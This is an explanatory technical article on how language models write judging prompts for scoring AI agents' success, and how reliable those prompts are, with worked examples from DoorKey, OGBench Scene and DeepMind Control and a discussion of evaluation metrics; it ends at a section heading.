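# Judging prompts written by language models: how they are generated and how far they can be trusted without validation

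## What a judging prompt is and why a model is asked to write it

A judging prompt is a set of instructions for a language model to decide whether a piece of work succeeded. Developers use these prompts to measure the success rate of AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. The model that returns the verdict, called the judge model, may be a language model that reads text or a vision-language model that also takes in images or video. It usually evaluates a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's attempt and can include actions, screenshots, tool results and video frames. The judging prompt can be written by a person or by another model, called the generator model, which is sometimes given only the name of the task. Nobody can tell from the prompt alone how often the verdicts will be right.

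### One task, two ways to check it

DoorKey is a small grid world in which researchers test learning agents. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and get to a green goal square. Researchers need a way to tell whether the agent has done this.

This is easy inside the simulator. The software stores each tile as three numbers, for the object, its colour and its state. A door's state, for example, is 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked. A few lines of code read these numbers and the agent's position. If the agent reaches the goal, the episode ends with a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an agent that uses half the allowed steps earns 0.55. An agent that runs out of steps first earns 0.

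Such a check always identifies the agent's position correctly, but it can still test for the wrong thing, because a person had to decide what counts as success. In the Farama Foundation's *Unlock*, a simpler task in the same family, the agent only has to open the door. An agent that opens the door and then wanders until time runs out has succeeded at Unlock but failed at DoorKey.

In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model in place of the code. To find the parts of an agent's experience that were most worth learning from, they cut the experience into 32-frame clips and asked a one-billion-parameter model about each: "Does this clip contain a clear instance of goal satisfaction anywhere in it?" The rest of the prompt tells the model not to guess, to answer No if no success is visible, and to reply only Yes or No. The model sees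 pictures of the grid but has no access to the numbers behind them.

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the general procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the item being judged, C is the context, which is mostly the judging prompt, ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. E can be a score, a yes or no, a preference between two candidates or a choice from a list. The formula does not guarantee that E is correct, and Gu and colleagues add a second formula for validated judges.

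For agents, the yes-or-no form goes back at least to *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), whose template reads "Did the robot/agent/person successfully {task}?" That project trained its judge on trajectories that people had labelled as successes or failures. Sharony and colleagues used the same question without training the judge.

A programmed check is the better choice where one exists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method in its guidance on building tests. Often, though, no such check is available. Many videos of robots handling objects have no record of whether the robot completed the task (Chen, 2026, *RoboJev*). *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that rule-based checkers for agents that operate smartphones need separate engineering for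 every task and extend poorly to new apps. Other tasks have too many right answers for a programmed check. In an example from *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), the instruction is to reword a slide's title, and "The King of the Jungle" and "The Great Cat" could both be acceptable.

A check on the end state also ignores the steps the agent took to get there. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of long computer tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent scores zero on such a check whether it fails at the first step or the ninth. Having people read the trajectories instead is slow. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and labelling 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours.

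Model judges cost far less and are often right. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested combinations of method and model on 931 smartphone trajectories with human labels. The best combination was 90.9% accurate, while the worst, at 76.4%, is a poor basis for ranking agents. Pairs of human annotators on the same project agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

### Hundreds of tasks, hundreds of prompts

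One generic prompt can serve any number of tasks, so adding a task doesn't require writing a new prompt. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, includes a prompt with slots for the agent's instruction and trajectory, five guidelines (such as being impartial and looking for errors), and a fixed format for the verdict, TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets.

The drawback is that the judge model has to infer what counts as success. The DoorKey prompt gives it even less information, since it names neither the goal nor the key nor the door. Sharony and colleagues compared the judge's answers with the simulator's record on 2,000 clips and found 185 that the judge had passed although the agent had not reached the goal. In 137 of those, the agent had picked up the key or opened the door. A judge that hasn't been told the goal could easily mistake either of these for it. The vague wording is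 probably not the only cause, but it is an obvious one to fix.

The fix is to write criteria for each task, which takes many hours. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 web-research tasks, each with its own judging script built around a rubric, a list of separately checkable criteria. The rubrics average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603. *Mind2Web 2* calls writing the scripts from scratch "prohibitively demanding", so a language model drafted them and people corrected every draft in two stages. Creating the tasks and scripts still took at least 1,000 hours. For PPT-Eval, two models drafted the rubrics for 120 tasks, and six people then spent about 150 hours revising them, or 75 minutes per task. At that pace, WebVoyager, a web benchmark with 643 tasks, would need about 800 hours.

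Models already write a good share of the criteria in current benchmarks, and people still read and correct them. A generator model that turns a list of task names straight into finished judging prompts saves people this work, but it also removes the step where these projects caught their mistakes.

### Two meanings of "meta-prompting"

The instructions given to a generator model are called a meta-prompt, which is a prompt whose output is another prompt. "Meta-prompting" also has another meaning in the literature, and the two are easy to confuse because both date from 2024.

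Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, use that name for a method of answering hard questions in which one model directs copies of itself. A copy of GPT-4, the conductor, reads the question and writes an instruction for an "expert", such as a mathematician. A program extracts the instruction and passes it to a fresh copy of GPT-4, which receives only what the conductor included. The expert's reply is added to the conductor's conversation history, and the process repeats until the conductor marks an answer as final. With a Python interpreter among the experts, this method beat plain prompting by 17.1% on average over a set of tasks that included the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, and chess positions with a mate in one. GPT-4 and these scores are long out of date. The conductor does write prompts, but each is for a single question, and the user receives an answer rather than a prompt.

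In the other sense the user gets the prompts and keeps them. An early example comes from image recognition, in Mirza and colleagues' *Meta-Prompting for Automating Zero-shot Visual Recognition with LLMs* (2024). CLIP, an early vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with a piece of text about each possible class, and its accuracy depends heavily on that text. "A photo of a" followed by the class name works much better than the bare name, and the average of many varied descriptions works better again. Writing those descriptions by hand for every class in every dataset takes too long, so Mirza and colleagues had a language model do it. Their meta-prompt has three parts:

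1. System instructions, which explain that the model will see example prompts for one dataset and must produce a given number of diverse prompts for another, without repeats and in a form that a Python script can use.
2. An example task. This is always a dataset of textures, with a short description and handwritten prompts such as "What does the texture of <class name> look like?"
3. The new task's name and description, copied from the dataset's web page or a public interface.

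Only the third part changes. For ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons, tattoos, graffiti and toys, the model's output included "Describe the artistic representation of the <class name>." A script then puts each class name into the slot and sends the result back to the language model, which writes the descriptions that CLIP compares with the images. Across 20 datasets, this improved recognition over plain CLIP by an average of 5.0% when a GPT model wrote the text and 4.5% when the open model Mixtral did.

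These prompts describe pictures rather than judge anything, but the method is easy to adapt to judging prompts. Sharony and colleagues' template for turning a task's name into a judging prompt has the same parts in the same order. The evidence doesn't transfer, however. Mirza and colleagues could show that their generated prompts helped because all 20 datasets came with correct answers. A developer who wants a judging prompt for a new task usually has no such answers, and one with a reliable programmed check would have little need for a judge.

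### Counting a judge's errors

Where trusted labels exist, a four-cell table shows most of what there is to know about a yes-or-no judge. In this table, which covers the 2,000 DoorKey clips, the counts for the two kinds of error, 185 and 3, are those reported by Sharony and colleagues. The other two counts are calculated from their published rates and could be off by about ten clips.

| | Agent reached the goal | Agent did not | Total |
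|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answered Yes | 410 | 185 | 595 |
| Judge answered No | 3 | 1,402 | 1,405 |
| Total | 413 | 1,587 | 2,000 |

The usual measures are different ways of dividing up these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 1,812 / 2,000 = 0.91 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of true successes that the judge passes | 410 / 413 = 0.99 |
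| Specificity | share of true failures that the judge fails | 1,402 / 1,587 = 0.88 |
| Precision | share of Yes verdicts that are true successes | 410 / 595 = 0.69 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the least informative of these when successes are rare. A judge that answered No to every clip would have an accuracy of 0.79 here, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

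Kappa makes a similar allowance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two parties would agree if each answered at random but kept its usual rate of Yes answers. In the table, the judge answers Yes for 29.8% of clips and the correct answer is Yes for 20.7%, so chance agreement is 0.62 and kappa is (0.91 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.75. The judge that always answers No has a kappa of zero.

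The judge reports a success rate nearly 1.5 times the true one, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.94. Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this with simple arithmetic.

Precision depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judge. The clips came from agents at six stages of training, from random to fully trained, and about a fifth were successes. If only one in twenty had been successes, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had a precision of about 0.31, meaning most of its Yes verdicts would have been wrong. Precision measured on one collection of trajectories is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different success rate.

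There is also a trade-off between precision and sensitivity. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on 292 trajectories of web agents, 32% of them successful. A decision model called Kev-4B found 88.0% of the successes with a precision of 65.3%. Judges built on generative language models had higher precision, between 77% and 89%, but lower sensitivity, between 35% and 65%. These stricter judges would suit a developer collecting examples of good behaviour, but not one looking for every sign that an agent can do the task.

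Many judges return a score, and the developer then picks a threshold above which the score counts as success. AUC measures how well the scores rank successes above failures, without depending on a particular threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Sharony and colleagues' judge reached an AUC of 0.98 on clips that were not used to choose the threshold. Two other models given the same prompt reached 0.92 and 0.89, but their best thresholds were 0.12 and 0.89, compared with 0.50 for the first judge. Moving the first judge's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 cut its balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.58, although its ranking of the clips stayed the same. A high AUC means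 that a good threshold exists, but finding it generally takes labelled cases. Chen reports an AUC of 0.993 and a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a judge of robot videos, on 268 episodes that all came from one model of robot.

For graded scores, such as partial credit on a rubric, researchers often report a rank correlation. One such measure, Kendall's tau, compares the number of pairs of cases that the judge and the human rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gandhi and colleagues report a tau of 0.77 for their corrected rubrics.

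All of these measures treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree too. In OSWorld-Pro, two people working independently reached a kappa of 0.940 on whether a step completed a subgoal and 0.847 on whether the subgoal was feasible. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best judge that Wang and colleagues tested for OSWorld-Pro, also did better on completion than on feasibility. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for Yes and the F1 for No, was 94.3 on completion, compared with 97.6 for a second human, and 61.9 on feasibility, compared with 91.6 for the human.

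## From a task name to a judging prompt

Sharony and colleagues wrote the DoorKey prompt by hand, along with another for a simulated robot arm. They also provide a template that a generator model can use to write prompts for other tasks. The user fills in only a task identifier, the short name that a benchmark gives a task, such as "humanoid-run". Much of what can go wrong is visible in the template and its examples, before any judge is run on a video.

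### The two handwritten prompts

The robot arm works in Scene, an environment from the robotics benchmark *OGBench* (2024). It faces a cube, a sliding drawer, a sliding window and two buttons. One button locks and unlocks the drawer, and the other does the same for the window. Sharony and colleagues used the predefined tasks 3, 4 and 5. The arm has 750 steps in each task to unlock things, move them and, in task 5, lock them again.

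The Scene prompt opens with "Is there at least one clear instance of goal satisfaction in these frames?" The judge model's next instruction is to look for "contact + displacement consistent with the goal", and the prompt lists four kinds: lifting something off a surface, placing it in a receptacle, opening or closing a moving part, and bringing something to a target zone. The rest is nearly the same as in the DoorKey prompt, and both end with an instruction to reply with exactly "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

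The prompt deliberately refers to "the goal" without stating it. One text serves all three sizes of the DoorKey grid, and the other serves all three Scene tasks, although their goals differ. The method also accepts detailed prompts for individual tasks, but Sharony and colleagues found the model's general understanding of scenes "sufficient for our purposes", and with a generic prompt they did not have to define success for every task.

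Those purposes could tolerate some wrong verdicts, because the verdicts decide only which parts of its past experience an agent trains on more often. A clip in which the arm opens the drawer can be worth replaying even if the arm never finishes the task, so a loose definition of success does little harm. Sharony and colleagues also draw at least half of every training batch at random, so the agent still sees clips the judge wrongly rejected. A developer who counts Yes verdicts to get a success rate has neither protection against the judge's errors.

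Their records from Scene task 5 show how loose the judge was. After 250,000 training steps, 18.8% of the stored steps belonged to clips that the judge had passed, but only 1.4% both belonged to such clips and came from successful episodes. About 93% of the steps that the judge passed therefore came from episodes in which the arm did not complete the task, so the judge's verdicts would have been useless for counting successes. The agents still learned well from this selection, reaching a success rate of 94%, compared with 44% for agents that replayed their experience uniformly.

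### The template

The meta-prompt is a single message to the generator model, with four parts:

1. **The role and the job.** The user addresses the model as an expert in reinforcement learning and vision-language models, announces a short clip of an agent, and asks for one text prompt. That prompt must get a yes-or-no judgment on whether "goal satisfaction / competent task progress" is clearly visible.
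2. **Four requirements.** The generated prompt should rely on visible physics and outcomes rather than the rules of a particular simulator. Where it helps, it should name broad categories of evidence, such as contact and displacement for handling objects or reaching a region for navigation. It must tell the judge not to guess and to answer No unless success is clearly visible. It must end with the fixed line about answering Yes or No.
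3. **Two few-shot examples.** These are worked examples that show a model what kind of output the user wants. Sharony and colleagues used their own two prompts, under the labels "Minigrid-doorkey" and "OGBench-scene-task-4".
4. **The current request.** This has a slot for the task's name and a slot for "Optional Human Context".

The user announces the clip in the first part, but the template has no slot for it, and Sharony and colleagues don't explain why. Unless somebody attaches a video separately, the generator works from the task name and whatever context the user adds. A clip could help by showing the generator what the scene looks like. It could also mislead, because a generator given one agent's attempt may describe that attempt instead of the goal. Anyone using the template without a clip should delete the sentence announcing it, because a model could reasonably respond with a request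 for the missing video.

The phrase "goal satisfaction / competent task progress" causes a more serious problem because it combines two different questions. An agent in DoorKey that picks up the key has made competent progress but has not reached the goal. Either reading works for choosing what to replay, but a success rate based on the second would count partial attempts as successes. The generator cannot determine which reading the user needs.

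### Three prompts for 28 tasks

Sharony and colleagues illustrated the template with the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and mechanisms that agents learn to move. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro model to group the tasks by what success looks like and to write one generic prompt for each group. The model sorted 28 tasks into three groups.

| Group | Tasks | What the judge should look for | When it should answer No |
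|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 12, including humanoid-walk, humanoid-run and fish-swim | Controlled, purposeful movement in a specific direction | The agent falls, flips or fails to move effectively |
| Stabilization | 10, including humanoid-stand and cartpole-balance | A stable, upright posture, reached and held | The agent looks unstable or falls |
| Interaction | 6, including finger-spin, finger-turn_hard and reacher-hard | Reaching a target, catching an object or spinning a mechanism "as intended" | The agent misses the target, drops the object or flails without contact |

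Most of the grouping is sensible, which shows that a name can convey a lot about a task. Humanoid-stand was grouped with the balancing tasks rather than with the other humanoid tasks, and ball_in_cup-catch with the tasks about touching a target.

Some of the placements lose part of the task, however. In fish-swim, the fish has to swim to a target, and the reward depends mostly on how close it gets. The locomotion prompt doesn't mention a target, so a fish that swims quickly in the wrong direction fits the description of success. The finger tasks have a similar problem, because finger-spin requires the agent to keep a hinged body rotating, while the two finger-turn tasks require it to bring the tip of that body to a target. The judge has to work out from the phrase "as intended" whether continuous spinning counts as success.

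Sharing a prompt between tasks is sometimes fine. Reacher-easy and reacher-hard, for example, differ only in the size of the target, which is visible to the judge.

All three generated prompts end with the required line, but none includes the rule against guessing. Each gives No as the answer for particular failures, such as falling over, but has no instruction for an unclear clip, for instance one in which the agent is partly out of view. The request that Sharony and colleagues print for this illustration repeats the rule about the closing line but not the rule about guessing, which may be why the model kept only the first. A developer can catch this kind of omission with a simple text search before using the prompt, but needs to know the task to find out that fish-swim has a target.

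### What Sharony and colleagues tested

All the experiments used the two handwritten prompts or, in one test, rewordings of the DoorKey prompt. Sharony and colleagues kept the first phrasing they wrote for each handwritten prompt. They didn't tune either prompt against the agents' results or choose it from several candidates, so a search for lucky wording did not inflate the results. They then put both prompts into the template as examples.

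They report no test of a generated prompt, either by training an agent with one or by comparing the resulting verdicts with correct answers. The DeepMind Control tasks appear only in the illustration. They did study thresholds, other judge models, rewording, error rates and deliberately corrupted labels, but only on DoorKey.

The main result doesn't fill this gap. Agents trained with the judge's help had average success rates 15–57% higher than agents trained with earlier methods, but those successes were measured by the simulator, not the judge. An episode was a success if the agent completed the task within the step limit, and each reported rate averages 32 evaluation episodes for each of five training runs. The improvement is good evidence that the handwritten prompts select useful experience. It is no evidence that a judge with either prompt could replace the simulator in measuring success,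 and it has even less bearing on a prompt that a model wrote for a different environment.

### A walk that passes for a run

The locomotion prompt serves both humanoid-walk and humanoid-run. The two tasks use the same simulated body and the same reward formula, and they differ in one number, the target speed. This is 1 metre per second for walking and 10 for running, which is about the average speed of a world-class sprinter over 100 metres. At every step the agent earns:

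reward = standing × upright × control × (5m + 1) / 6

The first three factors reward a raised head, an upright torso and gentle use of the joints, and none of them can exceed 1. In the last factor, m is the agent's horizontal speed divided by the target speed, capped at 1. An episode has 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is 1,000.

Suppose that a humanoid walks steadily at 1 metre per second for a whole episode and that the first three factors are always 1.

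| | m | Reward per step | Score for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged as humanoid-walk | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Judged as humanoid-run | 0.1 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Standing still, in either task | 0 | 0.17 | 167 |

As an attempt at running, this is only slightly better than standing still. But the humanoid moves purposefully in one direction, looks "stable and competent" and never falls, so it meets every condition in the generated prompt. A judge that follows the prompt should answer Yes for both tasks. The suite has no official pass mark, so a developer would have to choose one. Any mark above 250 would make the second Yes wrong.

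The opposite mistake is also possible, because the formula counts speed in any horizontal direction. A humanoid that runs sideways or in a wide circle can earn full marks, but a judge looking for progress "in a specific direction" might well fail it.

The video would probably be enough to tell walking from running. The humanoid simulation advances 0.025 seconds per step, so a 32-frame clip with one frame per step lasts 0.8 seconds. In that time, an agent at the walking target covers 0.8 metres and one at the running target covers 8 metres. A judge would be unlikely to tell 8 metres per second from 10, but it could tell either from a walk if the prompt asked it to. The same change to the prompt would help with walker-walk and walker-run, whose targets are 1 and 8 metres per second, and with quadruped-walk and quadruped-run, whose targets are 0.5 and 5.

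The main problem in this case was the request for one generic prompt per group. A prompt that has to cover walking, running, hopping and swimming can't specify a single target speed. The task name was less of a problem, because "run" rules out a walking pace and the target speeds may even have been in Gemini 3 Pro's training data, since the suite's code is public.

### One prompt for different end states

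The names of the Scene tasks convey much less. "OGBench-scene-task-4" identifies the environment and a number. The task also has a descriptive name, put-in-drawer, which covers the main action but not the locks. Task 5 is called rearrange-hard, which tells a reader almost nothing. rbalestr-lab's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.envs.ogbench_scene*, an adaptation of the environment, contains the exact end states:

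| Task | Cube | Drawer | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, rearrange-medium | At a set place on the table | Open, unlocked | Closed, unlocked |
| 4, put-in-drawer | In the drawer | Closed, unlocked | Closed, locked |
| 5, rearrange-hard | In the drawer | Closed, locked | Open, locked |

The programmed check in this code tests everything in the table. The cube, the drawer and the window must each be within 4 centimetres of their target positions, and both locks must be in the right state.

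Tasks 4 and 5 both start with the drawer and the window closed and locked, except that the cube is 10 centimetres further to one side in task 5. Suppose that the arm unlocks the drawer, opens it, puts the cube inside, closes it and stops. This completes task 4 but fails task 5, because the drawer is still unlocked and the window is still closed. The judge would receive the same prompt with two nearly identical videos, so it would be wrong about one of them unless the cube's starting position happened to change its verdict.

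The cues in the prompt push the judge towards Yes, because the trajectory includes placing an object in a receptacle and opening and closing a moving part. None of the cues is about locks. An arm that does everything else in task 5 correctly but doesn't relock the drawer would look just as successful.

The phrase "open/close articulation" also omits the direction of movement. The end state of task 3 includes an open drawer, while tasks 4 and 5 end with the drawer closed. The phrase fits all three tasks, and it also fits an arm that opens the drawer in task 3 and then closes it again.

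Splitting the episode into clips makes the judgment harder still. A full Scene episode fills up to 24 clips of 32 frames, and the judge sees each clip separately. By the time the arm presses the last lock button in task 5, the cube is out of sight in the closed drawer, and the clip that showed it going in may have ended long before. If the judge followed the instruction to answer No when success isn't visible, it could answer No on the clip in which the arm completes the task. To get a verdict on the whole episode, a developer would need to show the judge frames from all of it or keep a record of what the judge saw in earlier clips.

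### What the examples pass on

Few-shot examples usually influence a model's output at least as much as the instructions around them, and here they are also the only judging prompts in the template. Both examples have the same form: a question about whether success is visible, a rule for when to answer No, and the closing line. The Scene example adds a sentence that begins "Look for". All three of Gemini's prompts follow this pattern, with a question, a "Look for" sentence, and a condition for answering No. The interaction prompt also requires contact "consistent with solving a task", close to the Scene example's "consistent with the goal". The resemblance suggests that Gemini was given the examples, although the printed request doesn't include them.

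Both examples also encourage caution by forbidding guesses and making No the default answer. This should reduce false successes when the video is unclear, but it doesn't help when a clip clearly shows the wrong thing, such as a steady walk in a running task. Gemini's prompts also reproduced this caution less reliably than the examples' form, since none of the three forbids guessing.

Vagueness is the most damaging trait the examples pass on. The label "OGBench-scene-task-4" names one specific task, but the text beneath it was written for three tasks and contains nothing specific to task 4. A generator that learns from this pair will learn to turn a specific name into a generic prompt. The DoorKey example has the same effect more strongly, because its label mentions a door and a key and its text mentions neither. The template's first requirement, to keep the prompt independent of the environment,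 also encourages generic prompts.

Sharony and colleagues didn't vary the examples, so it's unclear how much of the vagueness comes from the examples and how much from the instructions. A developer who wants a success rate has good reason to change both. A better example for DoorKey would tell the judge to answer Yes only if the agent reaches the green goal square, and state that picking up the key or opening the door is not enough. This wording is also untested, but it includes the success condition.

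### What the human-context slot could repair

The slot for human context should supply whatever the task name leaves out. For humanoid-run, one sentence would be enough, saying that the agent must run much faster than a walking pace, in any direction. For Scene task 5, the context would have to say that the cube must end up in the drawer, with the drawer closed, the window open and both of them locked, and that a red handle means locked.

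The template gives the generator little help in using such information. Neither example includes any context, so neither shows how to turn a fact about the task into a criterion for the judge. The first requirement, to avoid simulator-specific rules, may even discourage the generator from using the information, because "a red handle means locked" is a convention of this simulator. A user who fills in the slot should also supply an example that uses it and remove or soften that requirement. The slot is of little use for prompts shared by a whole group, because a target speed for humanoid-run would be wrong for most of the other eleven tasks in its group.

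In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge does in Scene when it has this kind of information. Before every query, they put the same written description of the scene, which covered the position of each object, the meaning of the red buttons, what an open drawer looks like, and the rule that a cube that isn't visible is inside the drawer. They asked Gemma-4-31B, an open vision-language model, about one condition at a time and gave it two reference frames for each, one where the condition held and one where it didn't.

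| Condition | Share of frames where it holds | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cube in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

With a written explanation and reference frames, the model could easily read the hidden cube and the locks, which the handwritten Scene prompt ignores. But it was less accurate on "Is the window fully open?" than a judge that always answered No, which would have been right 63.9% of the time. Such context could therefore fix much of the confusion over locks, but task 5 also requires an open window, so the judge would still get many episodes wrong.

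A smaller model might gain less from the same context than these figures suggest, since Gemma-4-31B has about thirty times as many parameters as the judge that Sharony and colleagues used. Parac and colleagues also supplied the description together with the reference frames and did not measure the effect of the description alone.

A full statement of the goal isn't always enough either. As a comparison, Parac and colleagues gave the same model the scene description and the complete task, such as putting the cube in the drawer and opening the window, asked for the first frame in which all of it was done, and used the answers as rewards to train agents. None of these agents learned that task, whereas agents trained on separate questions about each condition succeeded 73% of the time. On the simpler task of opening both the drawer and the window, the success rates were 73% with the single question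 and 98% with separate questions. Splitting the task into separate questions probably explains part of the difference, but the method that did so also rewarded intermediate steps and allowed for the model's known labelling errors. These figures also measure how often the trained agents succeeded, rather than how accurately the model judged the frames.

Sharony and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a text description of the current goal to the prompt. This would take little extra writing in an environment like Scene, where one description of the objects can serve every task and each task needs only a sentence or two about its end state. Someone who knows the task still has to write those sentences or point the generator to a document or code that contains them.

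## Generators that are given more than a name

Many methods give the generator model more than a task's name. The extra input can be the full text of the task, facts about the environment, the work to be judged, expert rubrics for similar tasks, or verdicts from people. Each can supply information that a name like "OGBench-scene-task-4" leaves out, but someone has to obtain it. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from judging written answers rather than agents.

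### The full task text

Most benchmarks have a written instruction for each task, so giving it to the generator takes almost no extra work. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge for agents that uses this instruction. A model reads the task and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each about one explicit requirement. A second model call removes questions that are redundant or only loosely related to the task. The rest of the system searches the agent's log for evidence on each question, answers the questions one by one and combines the answers into a verdict.

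One task in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, is to give the unabbreviated name of the city that holds a certain collection of Vietnamese specimens. The generated checklist included a separate question about abbreviations. The agent answered "St. Petersburg", so the judge answered No to that question and failed the attempt. A generator given only a task identifier would have had no access to this requirement.

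The generator can also take the text too literally. Another task began by casting the agent as the vampire hunter Van Helsing, who had to investigate a village. The checklist included whether the AI agent had travelled to the village and chased the vampire home, which nobody could confirm from a log.

Bhonsle and colleagues compared the whole system with a plain GPT-4o judge on 42 GAIA tasks and 38 programming tasks from BigCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 61.9% on GAIA (two tasks) and from 63.2% to 73.7% on BigCodeBench (four tasks). The plain judge saw only the agent's final output, so some of this gain may come from reading the log rather than from the checklist.

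The BigCodeBench result is weaker than it looks. The agent had succeeded on 28 of the 38 tasks, so a judge that always answered Yes would also have scored 73.7%. The published figures are also inconsistent. The plain judge's recall is given as 100%, which would make it right on at least those 28 tasks, but its stated accuracy corresponds to only 24 correct judgments.

An earlier test isolates the effect of the checklist better, because Bhonsle and colleagues improved only the part of the system that generates criteria. The number of correct verdicts rose from 6 to 10 out of 11 on BigCodeBench and stayed at 7 out of 10 on GAIA. But they had used the same tasks to find the system's faults, so the improvement on new tasks could be smaller.

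### Facts from the environment

A task's text often doesn't specify the correct end state. For example, an instruction to cancel the most recent pending order doesn't identify the order. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had a model look up such facts before anyone attempted the task. They wanted to produce training data for a small web agent.

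The model, Gemini 3 Pro, explored one of six websites for up to 20 steps while playing an assigned persona. It then wrote two tasks based on what it had seen, each with a hint about what success would look like (for example, that a repository should contain a new file with a particular name). This process produced 3,000 tasks. An agent attempted each task without seeing the hint, and a judge received the task, the hint and the agent's trajectory.

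To measure the effect of the hints, Lù and Reddy removed them and judged 2,968 of the trajectories again. The verdict changed for 632 of them (21.3%), 144 in one direction and 488 in the other. Lù and Reddy describe the 144 inconsistently, both as trajectories that passed only with the hint and as false successes that the hints had caught, so it is unclear whether the hints made the judge stricter or more lenient. Either way, the net change of 344 verdicts moves the agent's measured success rate by about 12 percentage points.

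Lù and Reddy had no human labels for these trajectories, so nobody checked which set of verdicts was more accurate. Their evidence for the hints is indirect. A model trained on 600 trajectories that had passed with hints succeeded on 37.8% of 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The same model trained on 600 trajectories that had passed without hints succeeded on 35.4%. The difference is about nine tasks, which could easily be chance.

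The method also depends on writing the task and the hint together. A developer with an existing benchmark would have to run a model in each environment with the task already written, which Lù and Reddy did not test. It should still be a good way to fill the human-context slot in Sharony and colleagues' template, at least where the model can look up the end state.

### The work being judged

A generator can also be given the work being judged and write a new judging prompt for each case. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tests this on pairs of answers to questions about images. The generator receives the question, both answers and a meta-prompt that asks for criteria and step-by-step instructions specific to the example. GPT-4.1 both writes the prompts and follows them to pick the better answer.

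Judges that compare two answers often change their choice when the answers swap places, so Jwa and colleagues also tested each pair in both orders. These are the results on the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench. The amount of text that the model reads and writes is given relative to the standard prompt and averaged over this benchmark and a second one.

| Judging prompt | Accuracy in one order | Same choice in both orders | Right in both orders | Cost |
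|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard prompt | 0.629 | 0.801 | 0.529 | 1.0 |
| New prompt per case, fixed meta-prompt | 0.661 | 0.727 | 0.529 | 2.5 |
| New prompt per case, meta-prompt revised throughout | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.646 | 10.9 |
| The same, only for pairs where the order mattered | 0.676 | 0.940 | 0.648 | 3.9 |

With a fixed meta-prompt, accuracy rose by about three points, but the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders didn't change. The share it got wrong in both orders, calculated by subtracting the share it got right in both from the share with a consistent choice, fell from 27.2% to 19.8%. The share where the choice depended on the order rose by the same amount, from 19.9% to 27.3%. In effect, the new prompts replaced some consistent mistakes with choices that depended on the order. Those choices are right in one of the two orders, which accounts for the whole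 gain in accuracy.

The third row adds a way to learn from earlier cases. After each verdict, the model criticises its own reasoning and writes tips for future prompts. After every four cases it works these tips into the meta-prompt, and when the meta-prompt passes 10,000 characters the model condenses it to about half its length. The model has to find its mistakes without human labels. Adding this step improved accuracy on VL-RewardBench but not on Multimodal RewardBench, where the share of cases judged correctly in both orders fell from 0.747 to 0.727.

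The version in the last row first judges each pair with the standard prompt in both orders. If the two choices agree, it keeps that choice. Only the other pairs get their own prompts and contribute to the meta-prompt. This was the only version that raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders on both benchmarks, to 0.648 and 0.808. About 14% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench went from an inconsistent choice to a consistent one, and most of the new choices were right.

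Its weakness is that it never revisits a wrong choice that the judge makes in both orders. On VL-RewardBench, the judge using the standard prompt made the same choice in both orders for 999 pairs, and 340 of those choices were wrong, so revision could not raise the share of pairs this version judges correctly in both orders above 0.727. The method also needs a capable model. When Jwa and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, the revised meta-prompts often led to unusable judging prompts.

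Measuring an agent's success rate raises two further problems. A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory has no pair of answers to swap, so a developer would need another sign of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated verdicts. And if the generator writes a new prompt for every trajectory, two attempts at the same task may be judged by different criteria, so it is safer to fix the criteria before the generator sees any attempt.

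### Rubrics for similar tasks

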